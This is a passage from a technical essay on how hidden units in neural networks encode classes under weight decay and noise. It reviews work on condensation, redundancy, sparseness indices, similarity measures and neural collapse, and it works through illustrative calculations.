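A simple calculation suggests another reason why noiseless training does not reach the sparsest code. It is an illustration and not part of the published theory. Take a ReLU unit with input weights w and readout weights a, and replace it with k identical units that have input weights w/√k and readout weights a/√k. Since φ(z/√k) = φ(z)/√k for ReLU, their combined contribution to the outputs, leaving out the common factor 1/N, is

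k × (a/√k) φ(w·x/√k) = a φ(w·x)

which is the contribution of the original unit. The total squared weight is also unchanged:

k × (|a|² + |w|²)/k = |a|² + |w|²

Weight decay alone therefore does not favor either one unit or k identical ones. This holds even if it penalizes readout weights more strongly than input weights, because the sum of squared input weights and the sum of squared readout weights are each the same in both cases.

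In the 500-unit toy network, for example, the outlier for the largest class has a readout weight of about 17 for its own class and an activity of about 29. A hundred units with readout weights of 1.7 and activities of 2.9 would together contribute as much and incur the same total penalty, but none of them would stand out clearly from the bulk.

In the ReLU posterior, too, an outlier of any size adds nothing to the energy E(t) to leading order, and neither does a second outlier with the same code. Multiplying the two outlier equations by ā and z̄, respectively, shows why: an outlier's two prior penalties and the benefit of its response sum to zero at the stationary point. This is consistent with van Meegen and Sompolinsky having to set the number of outliers by hand.

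Saturated sigmoidal units don't have this freedom because their activity stays close to 1. Two such units with the same code can divide a contribution only through their readout weights. Weights of 3 and 1 have the same sum as weights of 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 10 instead of 8. Weight decay therefore favors equal readout weights within a group even without noise. This may be why noiseless training comes so close to the predicted code in sigmoidal networks. Weight decay does not determine which group a unit joins, so a few units can still have deviating codes.

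### What noise adds

Noise can create the preference that weight decay lacks, because a long noisy run favors large regions of weight space as well as small squared weights. Every additional outlier makes the available region much smaller, by the earlier count for ReLU units. In the small network with 100 training inputs, an outlier for the largest class must be silent on the 50 inputs from the other classes, so splitting it in two shrinks the available region by a factor of roughly 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Gradient descent follows only the slope of the cost, so the size of the region has no effect on it.

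This account differs from the one based on local minima, although both could be partly right. A network stuck in a local minimum would have a larger penalty than the sparse solution, whereas a network with split outliers would have the same penalty. Comparing the final penalties of the noisy and noiseless runs could help separate the accounts, but would have to allow for the extra squared weight that the noise maintains. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky plot the penalty over time for both kinds of run but do not discuss this question.

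Models of representational drift, the gradual change in how neurons respond while behavior stays the same, provide some related evidence. *Stability through plasticity* reports that sparse solutions remained common when the representations and the readout weights drifted independently. This is only weak support for the idea, because the analyses are preliminary and the models describe brain activity.

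Ordinary training is also noisy, because stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a different small batch of examples. But this noise shrinks as the network comes to fit every example, while Langevin noise keeps the same strength throughout. The sparse code found with Langevin noise might therefore not appear with small-batch noise.

### Condensation: many units, few directions

Even without noise, training can make ReLU units point in the same directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) uses the term condensation for the tendency of units in a layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. It can be measured by the cosine similarity between two units' input weight vectors, which equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Two ReLU units with a cosine similarity of 1 can act as a single unit. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing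 Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) uses this property to compress networks by merging aligned units, which reverses the splitting calculation and leaves the output unchanged.

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether weight decay can cause condensation in a network that starts in the lazy regime. The main experiment is a regression problem with one scalar input and four training points. The target function is a sum of two ReLU functions, and the network has one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. The theory describes training by gradient flow without noise and with the same weight decay on all weights.

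The training error reached its minimum after 447 epochs, when the units still pointed in widely scattered directions. Weight decay then reduced the units' strength, which leveled off at around epoch 16,000. By then the directions had begun to converge but were still dispersed. By epoch 80,000, the units had gathered into two tight groups and the learned function closely matched the target. The error on new inputs also fell long after the network had fitted the training points. As in the toy task, the network fitted the data quickly and then reorganized slowly under weight decay.

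Weight decay can align units indirectly, although it acts on the size of the weights and not on their direction. It keeps the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the small remaining errors change the units' directions. For each possible direction, Xu and colleagues calculate how strongly these errors correlate with the response of a unit pointing that way. Units with positive readout weights turn towards directions where the network's output is too low, and those with negative weights turn towards directions where it is too high. With n training points, the correlation has at most 4n peaks and troughs, so the units can gather only around a limited number of directions.

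The pull also gets stronger as the weights shrink. The outputs fall short of the targets by a fraction of about λ/(κ + λ), where κ measures how readily the outputs respond to small changes in the weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. As the weights shrink and κ drops from 1,000 times λ to 100 times λ, the shortfall grows from about 0.1% to about 1%, so the errors that turn the units become ten times as large. The mathematical results depend on assumptions that Xu and colleagues base partly on their experiments, such as that each unit keeps responding to the same training points during part of the process.

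Their equations also imply that aligned units do not merge into one strong unit. For each unit, let a be the readout weight and r the length of the input weight vector. Weight decay makes a² − r² shrink exponentially, so a and r approach the same size. Two units with the same direction and equally balanced weights then grow or shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of their strengths stays constant. Noiseless training with weight decay can therefore reduce 200 units to two directions while many units still share each one.

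The less sparse ReLU codes in the noiseless toy runs may have a similar structure, with several aligned units in place of each outlier. This is a conjecture, because van Meegen and Sompolinsky do not report how closely the units' weights were aligned. A problem with a single input number and four training points is also much simpler than a problem with 100 orthogonal inputs, where aligned units must be silent on the same large set of inputs.

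Xu and colleagues found a related pattern in a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on an artificial task in which an ordered pair of symbols determines the answer, and withheld two of the pairs from training. With strong weight decay, the rows of two weight matrices in the first layer became aligned, and the network was much more accurate on the withheld pairs than without weight decay. The comparison doesn't show that alignment caused the improvement, since weight decay also made the weights smaller.

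### Where the activation function affects alignment

The activation function can influence how many directions the units choose. This is easiest to see in a network with one output and very small input weights, again as an illustration. The sigmoidal function is almost linear near zero, with the same slope φ′(0) for every input. A gradient step therefore changes a unit's input weights by an amount proportional to

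a φ′(0) Σ (y − f) x

where the sum runs over all training inputs x, with targets y and current outputs f. The sum is the same for every unit. All units turn towards the same vector or, if their readout weight is negative, towards its opposite, which makes two directions in total.

The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 however small the weights are, so the sum includes only the inputs that activate the unit. Units that respond to different sets of inputs can therefore turn in different directions. This difference applies to early training from very small weights, but the hidden weights in the toy runs start at their full prior size, so the calculation does not predict the final codes in those runs.

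Which activation function makes learning easier depends on what the units have to learn and which weights can change. In the soft committee machine studied by Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, sigmoidal networks can get stuck in the unspecialized state, while ReLU units specialize gradually. In the noiseless toy runs, the ReLU network is the one that fails to reach its predicted code. But the committee machine has fixed readout weights, so a unit cannot be divided as in the splitting calculation, and specialization there means that each unit matches a different teacher unit.

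### Redundant groups in image classifiers

*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) provides a more practical test, using larger image classifiers trained conventionally, by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. The researchers kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, removed the others and tested the network without retraining it. They drew 500 random subsets of each size.

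The experiment included a fully connected network that distinguished odd from even MNIST digits, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of color photographs. The last hidden layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 units, and random subsets of about 50, 100 and 200 units, respectively, were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. A linear map could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from a subset of this size, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units.

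Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. By these figures, the layer has room for about ten clones in the digit network and about five in each of the other two. Larger subsets made fewer errors on new images, and the errors fell as expected from averaging independent noise. A clone is a random sample of units that together carry the layer's information, but the units need not be copies of one another.

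A redundant code would be expected to produce such clones, because a random sample of 50 units will almost certainly include members of every large group. An analog code would also produce them, since every unit carries some information about every class. A strictly sparse code would not, because if three of 500 units carry the classes, a random subset of 50 has only about a 0.1% chance of containing all three. The clones are therefore evidence against strictly sparse coding in these networks, even though convolutional networks of this kind normally use ReLU. This agrees with the noiseless toy runs, where ReLU codes involved more units than the theory predicts. The comparison is loose, however, because the theory does not cover the convolutional architecture or the cross-entropy and hinge losses.

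The clones depended on weight decay. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without it, the reconstruction errors remained correlated and random subsets did not behave like copies of the full layer. The clones also required a nearly perfect fit to the training data. With weight decay, the full CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the larger subsets reached it over the next 20 epochs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even a network with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer misclassified about 8% of the training images, and no clones appeared.

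Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suspect that the unusual scaling of their weight decay explains why earlier work had not noticed class codes. They infer this by elimination, because the other main difference from standard training is the long noisy sampling, and noiseless training also produced codes. None of their experiments compares the scaled weight decay with a fixed one. Doimo and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay by a small search and still obtained redundant layers, so redundancy as such does not seem to require the special scaling. Their tests do not show which classes activate each unit, so these layers may or may not have contained the predicted groups.

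Neural collapse, which occurs in many conventionally trained classifiers, also cannot be used to determine how a network's units divide up the classes. In neural collapse, the last-layer activations for inputs of the same class become nearly identical late in training, and the class averages, measured from their common center, become equally long and equally far apart. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky find the same arrangement of class averages in their sigmoidal and ReLU networks, although individual units' responses still vary within a class. Neural collapse is compatible with different codes because rotating the hidden layer preserves it but generally destroys a redundant or sparse code.

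### Noise and penalties on activity

In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues varied the noise in units' activity and a penalty on that activity instead of on the weights. They used recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. Each network had 50 ReLU units with independent noise in their inputs, and training penalized the sum of their squared activities.

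The networks first received one of two colors and then one of two shapes, which could be wide or narrow. An exclusive-or of color and shape determined whether a reward followed. The width never mattered, and the color did not matter until the shape appeared. To test what the networks represented, Stroud and colleagues trained linear decoders to read the color and width from the activity of the whole population, and averaged the results over ten networks per setting.

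| Activity noise | Activity penalty | Color before the shape appears | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy to decode | Easy to decode |
| High | Low | Easy to decode | Hard to decode |
| Medium | Medium | Weak, but above chance | Hard to decode |

The networks performed accurately in almost all settings, except when both the noise and the penalty were high. Networks that solve the task equally well can therefore differ in how much irrelevant information they retain. In recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, the representation of irrelevant stimuli also weakened during learning. However, according to eLife's assessment, the evidence that the same mechanisms operate in the networks and the brain is incomplete.

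The decoders measure what the population represents but not how many units carry it, and the noise and penalty in this experiment might not affect that number. If a ReLU unit with activity s splits into k units as before, each has activity s/√k, and the sum of squared activities is still k × s²/k = s². Suppose each unit's activity has independent noise of variance σ² and stays far enough above threshold that ReLU doesn't cut the noise off. The noise variance at the output is then k × (a²/k)σ² = a²σ², the same as for the original unit. The plain sum of activities, however, would rise from s to √k s, so if the penalty were on that sum, splitting a unit into four would double it.

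## Measuring a coding scheme from hidden activations

To identify a coding scheme, we need to know how each unit responds to each class. We start with a table of activations with one row per unit and one column per input. Averaging the columns within each class gives every unit one number per class. With three classes, a layer of 500 units becomes 500 points in a three-dimensional space. An analog code appears there as a smooth cloud, a redundant code as a few dense clusters, and a sparse code as a single cluster with a few points far from it.

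### Assigning codes to units

The simplest way to turn class averages into codes is to apply a threshold. For sigmoidal units, ½ is a natural choice because it is the activity of a unit with no input. A unit with averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three classes then has the code 1-1-0.

ReLU units have no such midpoint, and the result can depend entirely on the threshold. In the toy task, the bulk units have an average activity of about 0.48 for the largest class and 0.35 for the other two. With a threshold of 0.2, nearly all of them get the code 1-1-1. With 0.42, most get 1-0-0, which would make a sparse layer look redundant. With 0.6, nearly all get 0-0-0. A threshold of about 17.5, half the layer's highest class average, selects only the three outliers. It is therefore worth trying several thresholds and trusting only the codes that stay the same over a wide range of them.

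Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* lists arbitrary thresholds among the reasons why recordings rarely settle whether neurons respond to one category or several. Another reason is that experiments use a limited set of stimuli. A unit with code 1-0-0 on the digits 0, 1 and 2 might also respond to 7, so a code only holds for the classes tested.

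Clustering the units by their class averages avoids the threshold, but many clustering methods return groups even where none exist. An algorithm set to find three groups will split the units of a linear layer into three, even though their class averages vary continuously. The groups count as codes only if almost no units lie between them. One safeguard is to form the groups with half of the inputs and check that the gaps remain in the other half.

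The next step is to repeat the assignment on inputs not used in training and count how many units keep their code. This matters because a code may not carry over to new inputs, as in the small CIFAR-10 network with sigmoidal units, which had a clear redundant code on its training images but none on test images. The check is pointless in the toy task, because a new input is orthogonal to all the others and so contains no information about its class.

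### Reading the readout weights

The coding scheme also affects the distribution of the readout weights. A single Gaussian indicates an analog code, several narrow peaks indicate a redundant code, and one peak plus a few extreme values indicates a sparse code.

A histogram for one class can have fewer peaks than there are codes. In the sigmoidal toy network, four codes produced only three peaks. Plotting each unit's weights for all the classes together separates the codes.

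Another measure is the share of the sum of squared readout weights that comes from the few units with the largest weights. For the first output of the 500-unit toy networks, the top three units contribute about 98% in the ReLU solution. The top three contribute roughly 5% in a linear layer with 500 Gaussian weights, and about 1% in a sigmoidal layer with large groups.

The size of a ReLU unit's readout weight means little on its own, because smaller input weights can offset a larger readout weight. Weight decay sets the balance between the two, but for a network trained without it, one should multiply each readout weight by the unit's typical activity before comparing units.

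### Testing whether codes freeze

Comparing weight samples from different times in the same run shows whether units keep their codes. Let P_γ be the fraction of units with code γ. If units switch codes freely, the fraction with the same code in two samples far apart in the run will be about Σ P_γ², which is ⅓ for three equal groups. In a frozen layer, this fraction stays close to 1.

A high value means little if the run was too short for units to switch. A linear network is a useful control because its readout weights should sample their whole distribution if the run is long enough. The test also requires persistent noise, because plain gradient descent eventually stops changing the weights, and every code then looks frozen whether or not barriers separate alternative codes.

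Unit 17 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so even two networks with frozen codes will agree only at the chance level when compared unit by unit. Reordering the units by code before the comparison shows whether both runs have the same coding scheme.

### Three indices for six units

Researchers often summarize a layer with one or two numbers instead of a full list of codes. A common class selectivity index for a single unit is

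S = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's highest class average and μ_rest is the mean of its averages for the other classes. It equals 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all.

The Treves-Rolls population sparseness, named after the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, describes all the units' responses r to one input or class:

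a = (mean of r)²/(mean of r²)

If all active units have the same activation and the rest are at zero, a is the fraction of units that are active. A low value therefore indicates a sparse response. Applying the same formula to one unit's responses to many inputs gives its lifetime sparseness. According to *Sparse Coding and Temporal Pattern Learning Co-Mediated by Dual Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, lifetime sparseness reflects how selective a neuron is, while population sparseness reflects how a whole population responds to one stimulus.

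The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activity occupies:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the activations, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of independent directions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k.

Suppose two layers have six units each, and the data contain three equally large classes. In the one-class layer, three units have the codes 1-0-0, 0-1-0 and 0-0-1, and the other three are silent. In the two-class layer, two units share each of the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1. Active units always have activity 1.

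| Index | One-class layer | Two-class layer |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity S | 1 for the active units, undefined for the silent ones | ⅓ for every unit |
| Population sparseness a, for any class | ⅙ | ⅔ |
| Participation ratio PR | 2 | 2 |

For an input of the first class, one of the six units in the one-class layer is active, so r and r² both have mean ⅙, and a = (1/36)/(1/6) = ⅙. In the two-class layer, four of the six units are active, so a = ⅔. The participation ratio is 2 in both layers because the three class averages form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane.

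### Where the indices mislead

Negative activations make the first two indices unreliable. Suppose six linear units respond to a class with 1, −1, 2, −2, 0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is zero, so a = 0, which would indicate extreme sparseness even though every unit responds. Taking absolute values first gives a = 0.78. For a large layer with Gaussian responses, absolute values give a = 2/π, or about 0.64, close to the ⅔ in the redundant example. The linear unit from the earlier example, with class averages of 1.41, −1.0 and 0.2, has a selectivity of 1.79, although the index should not exceed 1.

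An active bulk makes a sparse code look less sparse. If all units in the toy ReLU layer except the outliers were silent, its population sparseness would be 1/500, or 0.002. The bulk adds a total activity of about 200 to the outlier's 29, which raises the index to about 0.09. About 47 equally active units would give the same value, although only one unit strongly signals the class. The participation ratio changes less, rising from about 2 to about 3, because the outliers account for most of the variance.

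Averaging over inputs before calculating the index also changes the result. For a single input, half of the units in a ReLU bulk without outliers are silent, so the population sparseness is about 0.32. But different units are silent for different inputs, so their averages over a large class are nearly equal and the index approaches 1.

When classes differ in size, units with different codes can have the same lifetime sparseness. In the toy task, the first class contains half of the inputs, so units with codes 1-0-0 and 0-1-1 are each active on half of the inputs and have a lifetime sparseness of ½. Weighting the classes equally changes these values to ⅓ and ⅔.

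The selectivity index also ignores how much a unit's activity varies within a class. The measure d′, from signal detection theory, accounts for this variation by dividing the difference between two class averages by the typical spread within the classes. In the toy ReLU layer, a bulk unit has a d′ of about 0.2 between the largest class and either of the others. The d′ is roughly 40 for the outlier that codes the largest class, whose activity of 29 has a spread of about 1.

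### Population sparseness in image classifiers

Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020), in *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied population sparseness to AlexNet and VGG11, two convolutional networks that had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They averaged each unit's response over 50 validation images per category. Their index reverses the direction of the scale:

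PSI = (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N)

A PSI near 1 means that only a few of the N units respond. The one-class layer above would have a PSI of 1, and the two-class layer 0.4.

The median PSI was below 0.4 in every layer, and no category exceeded 0.6. The median tended to rise from early to late layers, with the largest increase at the last convolutional layer, though the first layer was slightly sparser than its neighbors. Liu and colleagues measured this trend with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if one quantity always rises with another and −1 if it always falls as the other rises. They repeated the test on 256 categories from another collection, Caltech256, and on altered copies of the trained networks.

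| Network and images | Kendall's tau, AlexNet | Kendall's tau, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Trained, Caltech256 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | −0.53 | −0.82 |
| Biases shuffled within each layer | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| ReLU removed after training | −0.21 | −0.32 |

The rise in sparseness therefore depends on both the learned weights and ReLU. But removing ReLU from a trained network does not show what a network trained with linear units would learn, because the weights adapted to ReLU during training.

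Categories with sparser responses also tended to be easier to classify. In AlexNet, the correlation between PSI and accuracy on Caltech256 was 0.43 in the last convolutional layer and 0.69 in the second fully connected layer. This doesn't show that sparseness caused the higher accuracy, because a category whose images all strongly activate the same few units could be both sparse and easy to recognize.

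Liu and colleagues conclude that all layers use sparse coding, but their result does not establish sparse coding as van Meegen and Sompolinsky define it. With on-off units, a PSI of 0.4 would mean that about 60% of a large layer is active. Liu and colleagues also removed the difference between outliers and bulk units before calculating the index, because they converted each unit's category averages to z-scores by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An outlier with averages of 29, 0 and 0 and a bulk unit with averages of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.40 both end up with the values 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

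The z-scores include negative numbers, so Liu and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which makes the PSI sensitive to the lowest value. If the z-scores for a category have mean 0 and variance 1, the PSI is about 0.1 when the lowest is −3 and about 0.31 when it is −1.5. They also report a similar trend with absolute values, but the correlations they give for it are negative (−0.44 and −0.52), which, taken at face value, means that sparseness fell from layer to layer.

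### Similarity measures ignore the units

Many methods for comparing representations start from the overlaps between activations for pairs of inputs. If H is the matrix of activations, with one row per unit, these overlaps are the entries of HᵀH, which is N times the kernel. Rotating the units does not change HᵀH, so a measure computed from HᵀH alone cannot identify a coding scheme. The participation ratio has the same limitation because rotations preserve the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

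A decoder trained on the whole layer doesn't solve the problem either, because it can undo any rotation. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* uses identifiability theory, the study of what data can determine about a model, to reach the related conclusion that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features only up to a linear mixture. The units can therefore represent the features together even if no single unit represents one of them.

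### Rotation controls

Rotations can, however, serve as a control. A researcher can calculate a statistic that depends on individual units, then recalculate it after multiplying the original activations by each of many random rotation matrices. If the original value is typical of the rotated ones, the statistic gives no evidence that individual units are special.

For a chosen class, let dᵢ be unit i's average activity for that class minus its mean over all the classes. A suitable statistic is

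C = Σ dᵢ⁴/(Σ dᵢ²)²

It equals 1 if a single unit carries the whole difference, and 1/N if all N units carry equal shares. Randomly rotating the activations of 500 units gives about 3/502, or 0.006.

The three coding schemes differ on this measure. A linear layer stays near the Gaussian value of 0.006 because a rotation leaves its statistics unchanged. The toy ReLU solution is higher, at about 0.4 for the largest class, because most of the difference comes from three units. A sigmoidal layer with three equal groups is lower, at about 0.003, because the large groups spread the difference more evenly than a Gaussian would.

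C can also mislead. With five classes and five equal groups of one-class units, C is about 0.0065, which is hard to distinguish from the rotated value. A histogram of the dᵢ would still reveal the groups, because it has two peaks before rotation and a single bell shape afterwards. An untrained layer also has a C of about 0.006, so a value that matches the control can mean either an analog code or no code. The class blocks in the kernel distinguish these two cases.

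The comparison with a bell curve has a precedent in the original sparse-coding models of natural images. In those models, according to Beyeler and colleagues, a coefficient was sparse if it was very small or very large more often than a Gaussian variable would be. By this standard, the ReLU outliers are sparse but the evenly spread sigmoidal groups are not.

### Matching units between networks

To compare two networks unit by unit, one can look for the pairing of their units that makes the responses most similar:

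D = min over π of Σᵢ |hᵢ − h′_π(i)|²

Here hᵢ lists the responses of unit i in one network, h′ refers to the other network, and π runs over all pairings. Reordering the units does not affect D, but rotating one layer generally does. In the six-unit example, two copies of the two-class layer with their units in different orders have D = 0.

Strict one-to-one pairing requires layers of equal width. The 2023 paper *Soft Matching Distance* relaxes the pairing by letting a unit split its match among several units of the other network. This suits redundant codes, because the number of units that share a code can differ between networks.

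Good matches can also arise by chance. If the comparison uses only three class averages per unit, a linear layer with 500 units contains a close match for almost any set of three averages. A better test compares responses to individual inputs, using half of the inputs to find the pairing and the other half to measure the similarity. Matching one network to randomly rotated copies of the other provides a baseline. Only a match clearly better than this baseline suggests that the networks share the tuning of individual units.

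### One function, many similarity matrices

Besides rotation, another reason for caution with similarity measures is that some changes to a network's weights alter its hidden activations but leave its output the same for every possible input. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of these changes affects the activations only by duplicating or rescaling existing responses, or by adding responses that do not affect the output.

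All three can alter the overlaps between inputs. In the one-class layer, suppose a silent unit with readout weights of zero starts responding to the first two classes with activity 3. The outputs stay the same, but the cosine between the activation vectors for these two classes rises from 0 to 0.9, so in the similarity matrix the network appears to barely distinguish them. This unit also has a clear code, 1-1-0, that does not affect the outputs. One should therefore always examine activations together with readout weights.

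Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the exclusive-or task. Gradient descent found six solutions with two ReLU units. These solutions formed two families whose similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. By adding units, Theiss and colleagues could construct networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated matrices, and networks that computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices.

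Wider networks allow more of this variation. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference matrix grows with width until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function the network computes. If the number of inputs P is at most one more than the input dimension, correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 are typically possible. Adding P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units to the smallest equivalent network is enough to allow the full range, which means 44 units for 10 inputs and almost 125,000 for 500.

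Minimizing the sum of squared weights removes much of this freedom. If a ReLU unit's input weights have length r and its readout weights have length s, its contribution to the output depends on the product β = rs. For a given β, the penalty r² + s² is smallest when r² = s² = β, which also fixes how strongly the unit contributes to the similarity matrix. Minimizing the penalty also removes units that don't affect the output. Theiss and colleagues showed that, under conditions that all six exclusive-or solutions meet, the networks with the smallest penalty all have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width.

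A unique similarity matrix does not determine the coding scheme. Splitting a ReLU unit into identical weaker ones changes neither the penalty nor their joint contribution to the matrix, so the same matrix can arise whether one unit or a hundred carry each feature.

### Neural collapse

*Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka, 2025) lists four properties of neural collapse for data sets with equally large classes. Activations within each class converge, the class averages are evenly spaced, the readout weights line up with the class averages, and the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. With m classes, even spacing means that the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common center, is −1/(m − 1). Van Meegen and Sompolinsky treat convergence and even spacing as the main properties, because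 the other two follow from them under minimal assumptions.

Both six-unit layers satisfy the two main properties exactly. In the one-class layer, the centered average for the first class is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Its squared length is ⅔ and its inner product with the average for any other class is −⅓, so the cosine is −½, as required for three classes. In the two-class layer, the squared length is 4/3 and the inner product is −⅔, so the cosine is again −½. Any rotation of either layer would also satisfy both properties, but only a reordering of the units is sure to preserve the coding scheme.

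Because activations fluctuate within each class, the sigmoidal and ReLU networks in the theory strictly violate convergence, even at infinite width. In the toy ReLU solution, two inputs from the largest class typically lie about 18 apart, mostly because of the bulk, while the averages of the largest class and a smaller one lie about 45 apart. Both distances grow as √N, so widening the network does not change their ratio.

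Van Meegen and Sompolinsky report that the class averages are evenly spaced, but when classes differ in size, this can hold only approximately for the outliers. In the toy task, the outliers' activities of 29, 35 and 35 give cosines of about −0.46 between the largest class and each smaller one, and −0.58 between the two smaller classes. Three equally large classes would give exactly −0.5.

*Wide neural networks trained with weight decay provably exhibit neural collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2025) proves that training can produce this arrangement. Most earlier proofs treated the last-layer activations as free variables and ignored the data and the rest of the network. This paper instead analyzes the training of a whole network that ends in at least two linear layers.

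They proved that variation within classes disappears if the training error is low and the linear layers are balanced, meaning that consecutive weight matrices satisfy Wᵀ_{ℓ+1}W_{ℓ+1} ≈ W_ℓWᵀ_ℓ. They showed that gradient descent with weight decay meets both conditions in networks with a wide first layer. If, in addition, the activations entering the linear part are not much stronger in some directions than in others, the class averages become orthogonal and line up with the weights. This last condition holds for solutions that are nearly optimal or that remain stable at large learning rates.

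The proof relies on linear layers, which have the same rotation symmetry as linear networks. A rotation changes neither the weight decay penalty nor the balance condition. The proof therefore guarantees collapse in layers where nothing requires a class to correspond to an individual unit.

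## Activation functions in other tasks and recurrent networks

The classes in the toy task are unrelated, but many real classes combine simpler variables. A red square shares its color with a red circle and its shape with a blue square. The activation function affects whether a hidden layer preserves or discards such relations.

### Coding a variable the same way in every context

Suppose a network receives red and blue squares and circles. Let u_red be the hidden layer's average activation vector for red squares minus that for red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue objects. The representation of shape is abstract if both vectors point in the same direction, which their cosine similarity measures:

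α = u_red · u_blue/(|u_red| |u_blue|)

A value of 1 means that the layer codes shape in the same way for both colors, 0 means that the two codes are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Neuroscientists call this measure the parallelism score.

If a layer has one unit for each of the four classes, u_red is (1, −1, 0, 0) and u_blue is (0, 0, 1, −1), so α = 0. If it has one unit for squares and one for circles, both vectors are (1, −1) and α = 1. Units that specialize in one combination of color and shape can therefore make a layer less abstract. But like other measures based on inner products, α is not enough to identify a coding scheme.

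Abstraction affects how well a linear classifier trained to tell squares from circles using only red objects works on blue ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) approximates the classifier's error on blue objects by Φ(−α|u_blue|/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue activations along the classifier's direction. If |u_blue| = 4σ, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

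### Tanh and ReLU networks on the same task

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares tanh with ReLU in networks with one hidden layer. The inputs formed four clusters, each made of noisy samples around a random point. The networks had to give one label to two of the clusters and another label to the other two. The readout weights were fixed at 1 or −1, but networks with trainable readouts gave similar results.

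Both kinds of network learned the label. The tanh layers mostly reflected the label and coded it abstractly, while the ReLU layers kept more of the original differences between clusters. Alleman and colleagues also tried to decode groupings that the networks had not learned, such as the first and third clusters against the other two. Over training, these groupings became easier to decode in the ReLU networks and harder to decode in the tanh networks.

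They explain the difference by the gradient step on a unit's input weights w, which is proportional to

Σ εᵢ φ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the clusters and εᵢ combines the output error with the readout weight. The slope φ′ determines how strongly each cluster pulls on the unit. Suppose a tanh unit has preactivations of 2 and 0.2 for two clusters with the same label. The slopes are 0.07 and 0.96, so the second cluster pulls about 14 times as strongly and the two responses even out. For a ReLU unit with preactivations of 2 and −0.2, the slopes are 1 and 0. Only the first cluster pulls, and the unit specializes in it further.

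To find out which property of tanh matters, Alleman and colleagues clipped ReLU at 1. The clipped function is never negative and is not symmetric around zero, but like tanh it is flat at both ends. Networks with it behaved almost identically to tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that its linear part covered zero had only a modest effect. In these tasks, saturation at both ends therefore matters more than whether activations can be negative.

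The hidden-layer code also depended on the inputs. When the label was an exclusive-or of two input variables, neither tanh nor ReLU produced an abstract code in the single hidden layer. With even a slight linear separation between the classes, tanh networks discarded most of the input geometry, while ReLU networks changed gradually as the separation grew. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made tanh networks switch back quite sharply to preserving the input geometry. Deeper networks and convolutional image classifiers showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, but its size varied.

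In a version with two labels, which is more relevant to class codes, about half of the ReLU units came to respond mainly to one of the four clusters, while the tanh units did not. These ReLU units resemble the one-class outliers in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks, but there are far too many of them for a sparse code. There were this many because of the design. They were the units with nonzero readout weights to both outputs, and the fixed readout prevented the code from concentrating in a few units.

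### How abstraction develops during training

Yang and colleagues calculated how α changes during training, starting with a linear network with one hidden layer. They assume four equally large classes and a readout that learns so fast that it is always optimal. They also assume that swapping squares with circles, or red with blue, does not change the pattern of overlaps in the inputs, the targets or the initial hidden layer. The average activation for each class then splits into orthogonal parts:

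μ(s, c) = G + sS + cC + scD

Here s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. G is common to all classes, S represents shape, C represents color, and D represents their interaction, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. This gives u_red = 2(S + D) and u_blue = 2(S − D), so

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = |D|²/|S|²

Only the interaction can make the code for shape less abstract. Each part has a strength λ, proportional to its squared length, which grows according to

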